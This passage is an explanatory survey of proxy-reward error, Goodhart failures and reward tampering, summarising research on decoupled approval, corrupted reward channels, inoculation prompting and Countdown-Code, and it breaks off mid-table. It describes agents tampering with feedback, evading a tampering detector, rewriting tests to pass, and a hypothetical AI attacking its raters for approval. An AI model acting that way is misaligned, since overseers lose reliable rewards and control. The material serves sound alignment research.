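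Those simulations generated clicks from the same kind of model that the correction assumes, but real logs can be messier. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) tried to learn the propensities and the ranking together from a real search engine's click logs, without swaps. The learned propensities did not fall from the top of the page to the bottom, as they should if searchers read downwards. The paper suggests that invalid clicks, malicious clicks and the way results look on the page may have affected them. The final method instead used fixed weights based on the share of clicks at each position, rising from 1 at the top to 2.51 in tenth place. These weights imply that searchers see the tenth result about 40% as often as the first, while the standard simulation of Joachims and colleagues assumed 10%.

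### Scoring an action that the system did not take

Unlike subtraction, inversion and weighting, decoupled approval doesn't need a number for the size of the error. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) for systems that can interfere with their own feedback, for example by pressing a button that raises every displayed score. At each step the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The system carries out one of them, a, and a supervisor scores the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to its score, and does not use a in the update.

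Let d(k) be the supervisor's honest score and c(a) the amount that the executed action adds to whatever score appears. With G as before, the average update is

average of [d(k) + c(a)] × G(k) = average of d(k) × G(k) + average of c(a) × average of G(k).

The last term splits into a product because the algorithm draws a and k independently. The average of G(k) is zero, so the term vanishes however large c is, and the update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted scores. In ordinary training, a and k are the same action, so the term cannot be split this way. The corruption then adds the average of c(a) × G(a) to the update, which is the direction that increases the expected corruption.

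A small example shows the cancellation. A system either works or tampers. Working deserves a score of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the displayed score. A single parameter θ sets the probability of tampering to σ(θ), where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The system currently does each half the time, and G is +0.5 for tampering and −0.5 for working.

| Executed action | Scored action | Displayed score | Push towards tampering |
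|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average push is −0.25, the same as with honest scores. Ordinary training uses only the two cases in which the actions match, and its average push is +2.25.

If tampering added 1,000 points instead of 10, the average push would still be −0.25, but single updates would be as large as 500. The average push would equal its standard error only after about two million updates, compared with about 220 when tampering adds 10 points. The designer doesn't have to know the size of the corruption, but large corruption slows learning.

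The proof assumes what Uesato and colleagues call additive, query-independent corruption. Each state of the environment may add its own fixed amount to the feedback, but that amount must be the same whichever action the supervisor is scoring. The executed action can affect the amount only through the state it leads to. The supervisor's scores must also be accurate and account for an action's long-term consequences, because the system maximises approval one step at a time.

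Uesato and colleagues think the assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for themselves. Suppose tampering in the example adds its 10 points only when the supervisor is scoring tampering. The push in the third row shrinks to −0.5, and the average over the four rows becomes +1, in favour of tampering. The outcome depends on how common tampering already is. If the system tampers with probability t, the average push is

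t(1 − t)(10t − 1),

which is negative as long as t is below 10%. In ordinary training the last factor is 9 whatever the value of t, so the push always favours tampering. This agrees with a conjecture in the paper that decoupling may still protect a system that rarely chooses such actions.

The experiments took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. In the main task the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and then opens a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the displayed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

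| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval matched the tampering rate of an agent that could not reach its feedback and so had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning appeared without decoupling. Tampering fell from 78% to 18% when the agent sought approval one step at a time, which gave it no reason to go looking for the blocks. A version of decoupled approval based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly, did less well,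 with tampering in 12% of episodes.

Unlike decoupled approval, which needed no description of tampering, the tampering detector was an attempt to describe the error and penalise it. The researchers trained a neural network on examples of tampering, and it detected every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained with the detector as a penalty learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

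Each result averages only two training runs. The supervisor was a neural network trained beforehand on the true rewards, so the tests provide little evidence about human approval. Agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score. Human supervisors would also have to judge actions whose results they never see, because the system took a different action.

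## What it means for a proxy's error to be unknown

Subtraction, inversion and reweighting all start from a description of the error. A designer without one can still write

true(x, y) = proxy(x, y) − error(x, y),

because any two scores have a difference. The equation holds even for a proxy that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the designer scores answers by rolling a die, and answer A, with a quality of 8, gets a 3. The error is −5, and subtracting it gives 8. But the designer had to know the 8 to find the −5, and anyone who knows the quality of every answer has no use for the die. "Subtract the error" is empty advice unless the designer has a description that gives the error on answers whose true reward nobody has measured.

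### Grades of knowledge

Designers can know more or less about an error, and what they know limits what they can do.

| What the designer knows | Example | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Form and size | A formula adds 0.01 points per word | Subtract the error exactly |
| Form, with a size that data can supply | A reward model favours long answers by an unmeasured amount | Estimate the size from trusted labels, then subtract |
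| Only a limit on the size | No score is more than one point out | Leave the error in place and accept a limited loss |
| Only a probability distribution | Each rating is off by a random amount with a known variance | Shrink the scores towards their average |
| Not even which features matter | Raters respond to something nobody has noticed | Optimise less, or look for new evidence |

These grades don't form a strict order, because a limit on the error gives only the worst case, while a normal distribution describes typical errors without limiting their size. One proxy can also have errors of several grades at once. For example, a reward model may combine a measurable bonus for length with random noise from careless raters and a preference that nobody has identified. Subtracting the length bonus leaves the other two errors.

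### What a limit on the error guarantees

Suppose the designer knows only that the proxy is never wrong by more than e, in either direction, on any answer the system could give. Call the answer with the highest proxy reward "chosen" and the answer with the highest true reward "best". Then

true(chosen) ≥ proxy(chosen) − e ≥ proxy(best) − e ≥ true(best) − 2e.

The first step holds because the proxy overrates the chosen answer by at most e. The next holds because no answer has a higher proxy reward than the chosen one, and the last because the proxy underrates the best answer by at most e. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward therefore loses at most 2e in true reward. No smaller limit would always hold. With e = 1, an answer with a true reward of 8 may have a proxy reward of 7, while an answer with a true reward of 6.01 has a proxy reward of 7.01. Choosing by the proxy then gives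 the worse answer, a loss of 1.99.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their ranking, so the maximum loss depends on the spread of the errors. In the A/B example, the errors are 2 and 5. Subtracting 3.5 from both leaves −1.5 and 1.5, so the loss can be at most 3 points, and the actual loss is 2.

The argument also works for policies, with average rewards in place of single scores. In tasks with many steps, however, small errors add up. If each step's reward may be wrong by up to e, the discounted total over an endless task may be wrong by up to e/(1 − γ), and the possible loss rises to 2e/(1 − γ), which is 200e when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

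A useful value of e is hard to find. It can sometimes be calculated from a written formula. For example, a bonus of 0.01 points per word, in a system that stops at 1,000 words, lies between 0 and 10, so it can cause a loss of at most 10 points. A reward model trained on human judgements has no such guarantee. If quality and scores both run from 0 to 10, no error can exceed 10, but 2e is then 20, twice the length of the scale.

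Optimizing against a reward model with a low average error can still select a badly overrated answer. Suppose the model scores a system's answers exactly right except for one in a million, which it overrates by 100 points. Its average error is 0.0001, and a designer who checks 10,000 random answers has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. Best-of-n selection with n = 1,000 will almost never sample an overrated answer, but with n = 1,000,000 it will do so 63% of the time. If the answers' true scores differ by less than 100 points, it will select an overrated answer whenever it samples one.

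### Shrinking noisy scores

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The types require different levels of knowledge about the error. In the regressional type, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, so a high score is partly luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. A designer may know the distribution of the noise without knowing the error on any particular answer.

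The same effect occurs when people rank investments or projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people should expect the option they choose to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

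Bayesian shrinkage corrects for this. Suppose true values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score adds independent normal noise with variance v. The expected true value, given the score, is

score × 1 / (1 + v).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose a single rater's noise has a variance of 3. One answer gets a score of 4 from one rater, and another gets an average score of 3 from twelve raters. Averaging cuts the noise variance of the second answer's score to 3/12 = 0.25.

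| | Score | Noise variance | Shrinkage factor | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with one rater | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Answer with twelve raters | 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The raw scores favour the answer with one rater, and the shrunken scores favour the other.

If all the scores are equally noisy, they shrink by the same factor and their ranking doesn't change. The designer gets a more realistic estimate of how good the winner is but still picks the same winner. In training under a KL penalty, multiplying every score by a quarter has the same effect on the final policy as making β four times larger, so shrinkage only makes the system optimise less.

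The designer also has to find the two variances. If scores have a variance of 4, and repeated ratings of the same answer show that noise accounts for 3, real differences must account for the remaining 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis can use the whole set of estimates to learn how widely true values vary.

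Shrinkage makes the estimates right on average, but it doesn't identify which scores are too high by chance. The true value of the answer with twelve raters still has a standard deviation of about 0.45 around the estimate of 2.4. Shrinkage can also lead to a worse choice when raters share an error. Suppose that answer is long and all twelve raters add two points for length, while the answer with one rater is short and gets no bonus. The correct estimate for the long answer is (3 − 2) × 0.8 = 0.8, which is less than the short answer's estimate of 1. The raw scores picked the better answer by luck, and shrinkage reverses the choice because it counts agreement between raters as evidence of accuracy. The formula also assumes normally distributed noise, and errors with heavier tails, which produce more extreme values, can behave very differently.

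### When the relationship between proxy and goal changes

A regressional error has the same distribution however hard the system optimises. An extremal error occurs when optimisation takes the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

The designer's model may be too simple. Suppose an answer of w words gains 0.01w − 0.000002w² points of real usefulness from its length. At 200 words, the squared term cancels only 4% of the linear term, and a designer looking at short answers would reasonably ignore it. At 5,000 words, it cancels all 50 points. Careful measurement of short answers could still have revealed the squared term, because it affects them too.

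Alternatively, the relationship may really be different beyond some point, as with a length bonus that stops at 1,000 words. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

goal = proxy + x when the proxy is at most a, and proxy + y when it is above a.

Measurements below a can establish x as precisely as the designer likes, but they contain no information about y. One of the paper's examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. An engineer who knows the instrument might be able to put a limit on y, but someone who has only readings from calm days doesn't know that y exists.

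Causal failures happen when someone changes a system instead of choosing among its existing states. A company with a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds may build many windmills in the windiest valley and find that they have slowed the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any uncertainty or mistake about the original relationships. A designer who knows how much each windmill slows the air can calculate the effect in advance, which puts the error in the top grade, but the effect can't be calculated from the original map alone. Training on a proxy can go wrong in the same way. Among answers written by people, references may be a good sign because careful writers include them. If a developer rewards references, a model can learn to add them without taking any more care.

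In the adversarial type, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error X, and an agent who knows this chooses which options the regulator will see. Suppose X and the option's value to the agent are each +1 or −1, with equal chance, and the agent offers only options where the two have the same sign. Half of these options suit the agent, so as a group they look harmless. But the regulator picks options with high scores, which mostly have X = +1 and therefore suit the agent. The agent has made X correlate with its own interests without changing the distribution of X, so a regulator who knows only that distribution can't detect the correlation.

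Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator pays others to raise the metric. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding cobras to kill. The authorities had not considered breeding, so the error depended on a feature missing from their list. In reinforcement learning, a system also finds its own way of raising the proxy. A known limit on the error still works against an adversary, because the proof of the 2e result makes no assumption about how the answer was found. But in a case like the cobras, the designer would need a limit that covers methods nobody has thought of.

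### Features that nobody has listed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model what can happen to features that a proxy leaves out. Neth describes the model and examines its assumptions in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources. The proxy rises with each feature it includes and does not depend on the others. As optimisation approaches the highest possible proxy reward, every omitted feature falls to its lowest value. If one were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

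In Neth's example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true reward is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best achievable state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true reward of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. A system that starts with 3 of each has a true reward of 6. Maximising the proxy raises happiness to 4.25 but eliminates beauty, which lowers the true reward to 4.25.

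The proxy minus the true reward is −y, so the error goes from −3 at the start to 0 at the end. A designer who checked only the final state would find that the proxy matched the true reward exactly. The damage comes from the difference between the error in that state and the error in the states the system passed over, so a designer can't judge a proxy by its accuracy on the behaviour it produces.

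Neth also shows that the omission isn't always harmful. A system that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty has a true reward of 4, and maximising happiness raises it to 4.25. If beauty could fall well below zero, the same proxy would do far more damage, so the outcome depends on the starting point and on how bad the neglected feature can get. In another of Neth's examples, the true reward is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x and y can add up to at most 5. Moving units from x to y increases both the proxy and the true reward, so the system can maximise both at once. The theorem does not specify how quickly the omitted features decline. It also assumes that the system can trade features against one another, which may be difficult when increasing one good thing tends to increase others.

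A proxy can also include the right features and weight them wrongly. Neth gives the example of using x + y when the true reward is αx + βy and nobody knows α and β. The designer knows the form of this error and could estimate the weights from trusted labels. Beauty, in the earlier example, is also easy to deal with once somebody has named it, because the designer can set a minimum level or look for a way to measure it. The designer can do neither for a feature that nobody has thought of.

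METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in one cybersecurity evaluation seemed motivated mainly by learning how its scorer worked. A designer listing what might raise an agent's score on such a test would probably think of stolen answers, but might not think of this motive.

### The dispute over "biased" human ratings

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, includes an influential argument about whether designers can describe the errors in human ratings. According to item 20, human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from their ratings also learns the errors, because it needs them to predict the ratings. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly maximising the rewards that human operators assign would kill the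 operators.

Designers may be unable to remove a "compactly describable" error because nobody has yet written the description down, and a system trained to predict ratings could pick up the pattern before they do. Yudkowsky also says that the list concerns problems people are not on course to solve in practice, in time and on the first critical try, without claiming that they are impossible in principle. Item 20 is therefore compatible with rater errors being correctable, given enough time and attempts.

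Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discussed the item in an online dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre accepted that a reward model learned from people would be wrong in places and that some value would be lost there, but he could not see why a model that was slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic.

Wentworth objected to the word "bias" because it suggests data that are nearly right. In his view, human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want in many situations. He describes Goodhart's law as a problem of generalisation, not approximation, because a proxy that was roughly right everywhere would do no great harm. The 2e result supports this last point, since the loss must be small if the error is small on every reachable behaviour. Wentworth adds that larger errors may be tolerable where the proxy and the true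 reward are both very low. The proof supports this too, because it uses only the errors on the chosen answer and the best answer, so underrating a terrible answer by 100 points does no damage.

Tyre offered a counterexample. At the age of 20 he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted towards lighter, quicker books. Tyre thought the page count had simply been an imperfect measure of what he cared about, and light books are hardly an unusual region where a good measure fails. The 2e result doesn't settle which of them has the better description. The page count greatly overvalued light books from the beginning, so it was never accurate everywhere. But if Tyre had seldom read such books before, the count could have matched his goal well on his past reading and failed when his habits changed. Tyre came to agree that the dangerous case is an approximation that is far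 from the truth in some region.

Wentworth cited research and everyday experience of happiness as evidence that ratings are poor proxies. People's reports during an activity don't match their later memories of it well, and they often predict badly what will make them happy. He suggested that queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but about 30% of the memory of it. These examples show that ratings can be substantially wrong even in familiar situations. But somebody has noticed and described these errors, and a designer who knew the two theme-park percentages could give the remembered queues more weight. The examples therefore only indirectly support the claim that ratings go spectacularly wrong in situations nobody has observed.

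Tyre mainly doubted whether so much precision is necessary. He thought that if developers gave a powerful AI a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations, the examples might rule out every harmful misreading and leave only differences that don't matter, even if people's own idea of happiness is vague. He would not mind if the AI decided that people could be happy as computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with beings that went through the motions of having fun without any conscious experience.

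Wentworth expected the AI to learn a reasonable concept of happiness, and thought things might turn out well if it pursued that concept. He worried that training would lead it to pursue high ratings instead. Whenever a rating differs from what the rater wants, a system that aims for the rating earns more reward than one that aims for what the rater wants. After training, the system could apply far more optimisation pressure to the same aim, for example by forcing the raters to press the approval button or taking over the software that records their verdicts.

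Tyre replied that training would penalise such behaviour. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI that understands how its training works and has the chance to attack simulated raters. It refrains because the real people watching would give it a bad rating. Outside the simulation, it attacks the real raters because doing so would produce good ratings. The AI needs no plan to deceive anyone. It has the same aim in both cases, so the penalties in training would strengthen the aim that causes the attack.

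This only partly persuaded Tyre. He suggested that an AI might learn early on not to harm people, before it had a detailed model of the rating process, and that some of that learning might survive. He thought GPT-4 looked more like a set of overlapping rules of thumb than a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. Wentworth conceded that the outcome depends on how AI develops. He also pointed out that item 20 applies only to a system that optimises hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training on human labels would produce one. The dialogue therefore gives stronger reasons to believe that ratings are a dangerous target than to believe that trained systems will adopt that target.

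The two also considered raters who know everything. Wentworth thought such raters would roughly remove the problem, since their ratings would always match what people want during training. But an AI that tries to make people happy and an AI that tries to have them rated as happy would behave identically throughout training, and could still behave differently afterwards. So even when a proxy has no error on any training example, people may not be able to tell which reward a system has learned to pursue.

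The comments on the dialogue returned to the equation proxy = true reward + error. One commenter disputed the claim that an approximation must be accurate everywhere, citing theorems in which hard selection on a proxy still gives unlimited true reward if the tails of the error meet certain conditions. Another disliked the equation itself because it suggests that the proxy contains the true reward plus some noise. One can call the difference between any two unrelated functions an error. When the first function reaches its maximum, this "error" will probably be large, and there is no reason to expect the second function to be high.

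The expected true reward of an answer with a given score depends on whether the proxy's error, meaning the proxy minus the true reward, is independent of the true reward. In two example cases, the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1, the proxy has mean 0 and variance 2, and both are normally distributed. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. If the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, an answer with the same score has an expected true reward of 0. The error in this second case falls by one point on average for every point that the true reward rises, so it isn't independent.

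The first commenter agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption and probably the biggest weakness of the theorems. They still considered the equation natural when the true reward has terms that the proxy lacks, or when the proxy includes terms that reward tricking the overseer. They argued that if a proxy tracks the true reward in training, it probably does so because of features in the data, not by coincidence. They agreed that the analysis so far covered only regressional failures and perhaps extremal ones, and said that people should also work on the causal and adversarial types.

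## The argument that correction does not carry over to unknown error

After a designer has removed every error they can describe, the proxy still contains the errors they can't. One might expect the result to be at least an improvement, so that repeated corrections would bring the proxy steadily closer to the true reward. The argument against this expectation has four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

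1. Removing an error takes information that the proxy itself does not supply.
2. Designers gather that information on a limited set of behaviours.
3. Optimisation leaves that set and selects for whatever error remains.
4. A corrected proxy can therefore be worse than the original.

All four are open to objections, and the objections limit how strong a conclusion the argument can support.

### The proxy alone does not reveal its errors

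*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved an extreme version of the first premise. In the paper, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, but it sees only an observed reward that may differ from the true one. Its regret is how much less total true reward it earns than the best policy for that environment would. If the agent can rule out no true reward function and no form of corruption, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, however it learns.

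The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead, and the corruption differs in just the way that keeps every observed reward the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most that any policy could earn in the original world and m the least. The agent's two regrets are then

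original world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

They add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so at least one of them is half that amount or more.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. A person can see that the shower reading is false, but the robot can judge only from its rewards, which fit equally well with a world in which the shower deserves the maximum reward and the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

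Designers know more than this theorem assumes. It allows a proxy that has no connection with the true reward, which is why the paper itself calls the result unsurprising. A second theorem assumes that at most a few states are corrupt, that good states are plentiful, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even then, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent settles in the state that shows 1. It would observe the same rewards if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 were really worth 1. Only those two states would be corrupt, yet the agent would lose 0.9 points at every step for as long as it runs.

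This is a worst case. An agent that starts out believing such worlds are improbable may do well on average if it is right. The missing information then comes from its starting beliefs, which it cannot check using the rewards.

The same paper shows that it would help if the agent could learn about a state's reward from other states. An ordinary agent learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor is faulty. If it could also learn about it elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen, it could compare the reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q different places. With q = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three of them must be correct and therefore agree.

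Like decoupled approval, this method needs no description of the corruption, so the first premise would be false if "information" meant a description of the error. The designer still needs a safe place or a value for q, and cannot infer either from the rewards. The vote also depends on most reports being right, so it would not remove a preference that all the raters share. Everitt and colleagues consider a correct majority a natural assumption for faulty sensors, but think other analyses would probably suit errors in human evaluation better.

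### Inoculation prompting

A different objection to the first premise comes from inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions and leaves the faulty reward or training data as it is. The developer adds a request for the undesired behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Qwen-2-7B on answers to programming problems, all of which cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. Some of the training prompts explicitly asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples, but did not learn cheating as a habit because the prompt already accounted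 for it.

The designer needs no trusted labels for this and no estimate of how much the cheating distorts the score, but does need to know what to ask for. Wichers and colleagues name this as a limitation. In one experiment, they trained a model to judge restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the rest always had low ones. Telling the model about this pattern during training greatly improved its accuracy on reviews where the pattern was reversed. A prompt that named food or shoe size instead did much worse. The wording can matter too. In a test on flattery, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than one to "respond" as if it was.

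In reinforcement learning, a broader description may be enough. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated an earlier Anthropic result by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations, including opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. When the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but in the unrelated situations they scored about the same as models that had never learned to. The added sentence did not have to list the exploits, although the rest of the prompt hinted at them. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the training environment.

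The researchers also tried to inoculate a model in advance, against training that a developer might not control, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view when questioned. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents. So far, inoculation works when a developer can give the model the right prompt while it learns the behaviour.

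Inoculation does not change the reward. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a program that cheated on the tests received the same reward with the inoculation prompt as without it. A developer who wants working programs still has a training signal that rewards broken ones.

The method can also leave behind a link between the prompt and the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 while fine-tuning it to answer trivia questions incorrectly. When they later restored the inoculation prompt and asked unrelated questions, about 22% of the answers were misaligned. The share was about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, which is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they inoculated a model against taking on the persona of Hitler by instructing it to adopt an unexpected character when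 role-playing. An instruction never to adopt such characters then brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes tried to stop the English inoculation prompt from triggering bad behaviour by replacing it in training with a new token that users cannot type. In a Qwen model that had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an earlier form of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after theirs. Their tests indicate that the token hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. Attackers with the weights could recover much of it in one of the two other models and about half as much in the other. The method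 also failed on flattery and harassment.

Inoculation therefore shows that a developer can limit the damage from an error without measuring it, but not that they can do so without knowing what kind of behaviour to expect. It also doesn't improve the reward.

### The evidence covers a limited set of behaviours

A designer measures a proxy's errors on an audit distribution, and what they learn may not apply to the behaviours that training produces. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a small environment where both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to compute. A model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a test in a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes,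 and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

The researchers first trained their models to imitate solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept had passed by cheating. The models hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, so an audit at that point would have found the test almost perfectly reliable. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on over 96% of problems. Its proxy reward kept rising while its true reward collapsed. Llama3.1-8B, which had the same preparation, almost never cheated.

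The designer can reply that auditing can continue during training. They can label new answers as the policy changes, as the method that re-estimates a checker's false-negative rate at every step already does. Khalifa and colleagues tested a version of this by reducing the reward whenever the model cheated. Even with the largest reduction, a successful cheat earned 0.25, more than an honest failure, but cheating fell below 20% and the true reward recovered. Nobody had to check the arithmetic to apply the penalty, because every cheat in this environment alters a file, and comparing that file with the original reveals the change.

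The models cheated differently outside this environment. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, they wrote the answers to visible tests into their programs, which a check for altered test files would miss. The penalty still reduced cheating, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. A correction can carry over in part to a form of the error it doesn't cover.

How well repeated labelling works also depends on how much the policy changes between one set of labels and the next. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers uses an exploit that nobody has noticed, and the designer labels 500 answers. The sample will miss the exploit 61% of the time. If the exploit scores five points more than any other answer, and the designer trains to the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1, the exploit's share of answers grows from 0.1% to about 13%. The next 500 labels will almost certainly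 include it, but by then the policy is already using it often. This delay does little harm if the designer can return to an earlier version, but much more if the answers have already gone to users. Training less between rounds of labelling and labelling more answers in each round both shorten the delay.

The labels must also reflect the true reward. If raters cannot recognise an invented source, their new ratings will repeat the old mistake, however often the designer collects them. Correct labels for every answer would make the proxy unnecessary, but Khalifa and colleagues want to avoid that expense. They achieved their highest true reward, about 0.78, by running an exact check only once, before training, to remove the cheating examples from the o4-mini solutions. Cheating then stayed near zero.

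The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that the evidence must stay fixed. A designer with trustworthy labels can update the audited set as the policy changes, but they cannot easily cover behaviours that the policy has not yet tried or detect errors that the labels share.

### Optimisation selects for the remaining error

If the audited errors are small, how much harm can the others do? Suppose the average absolute error on the audit distribution is ε, and the rarest answer has probability p. No single error can exceed ε/p, because one larger than that would raise the average above ε by itself. The 2e bound then limits the loss in true reward to

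2ε/p.

So a low enough average error guarantees a good result, but it has to be very low. For the earlier reward model that overrates one answer in a million by 100 points, the bound is 200 points even if no answer is rarer than one in a million. A language model can write so many different answers that the rarest is far less likely than that, which makes the bound far larger and the guarantee worthless.

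The theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes no assumption about how a proxy goes wrong. It implies that nearly every proxy is hackable, meaning that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because switching to a plan that scores higher on the proxy gains at least one point of true reward and loses at most the one point for the kitchen.

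This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in true reward. The two measures therefore rank these policies in opposite orders. Excluding policies with low proxy rewards doesn't help, because the theorem also holds among policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy.

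So correcting one of several errors cannot make a proxy unhackable in this sense. As long as the corrected proxy still ranks some policies wrongly, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. But it doesn't follow from the theorem that training will find that change. Skalse and colleagues point out that the definition also covers harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, as when a dishwashing robot's proxy gives it no credit for solving climate change. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the system can choose from only a finite set of policies.

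A stronger objection to the third premise is that selecting for error need not prevent selection for true reward. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas (2023) model the proxy as the true reward plus an independent error and examine the answers that score above a very high threshold. The outcome depends on the error's tail, which describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, harder selection brings unlimited true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the selected answers eventually drops back to that of answers chosen at random.

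Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are two proxies for it. One adds a normal error with variance 1 to the reward of every answer. The other is exactly right for 99% of answers. For the remaining 1%, it adds an error that is at least 1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability 1/x².

| Minimum score for selection | Average true reward with normal errors | Average true reward with rare, heavy-tailed errors |
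|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
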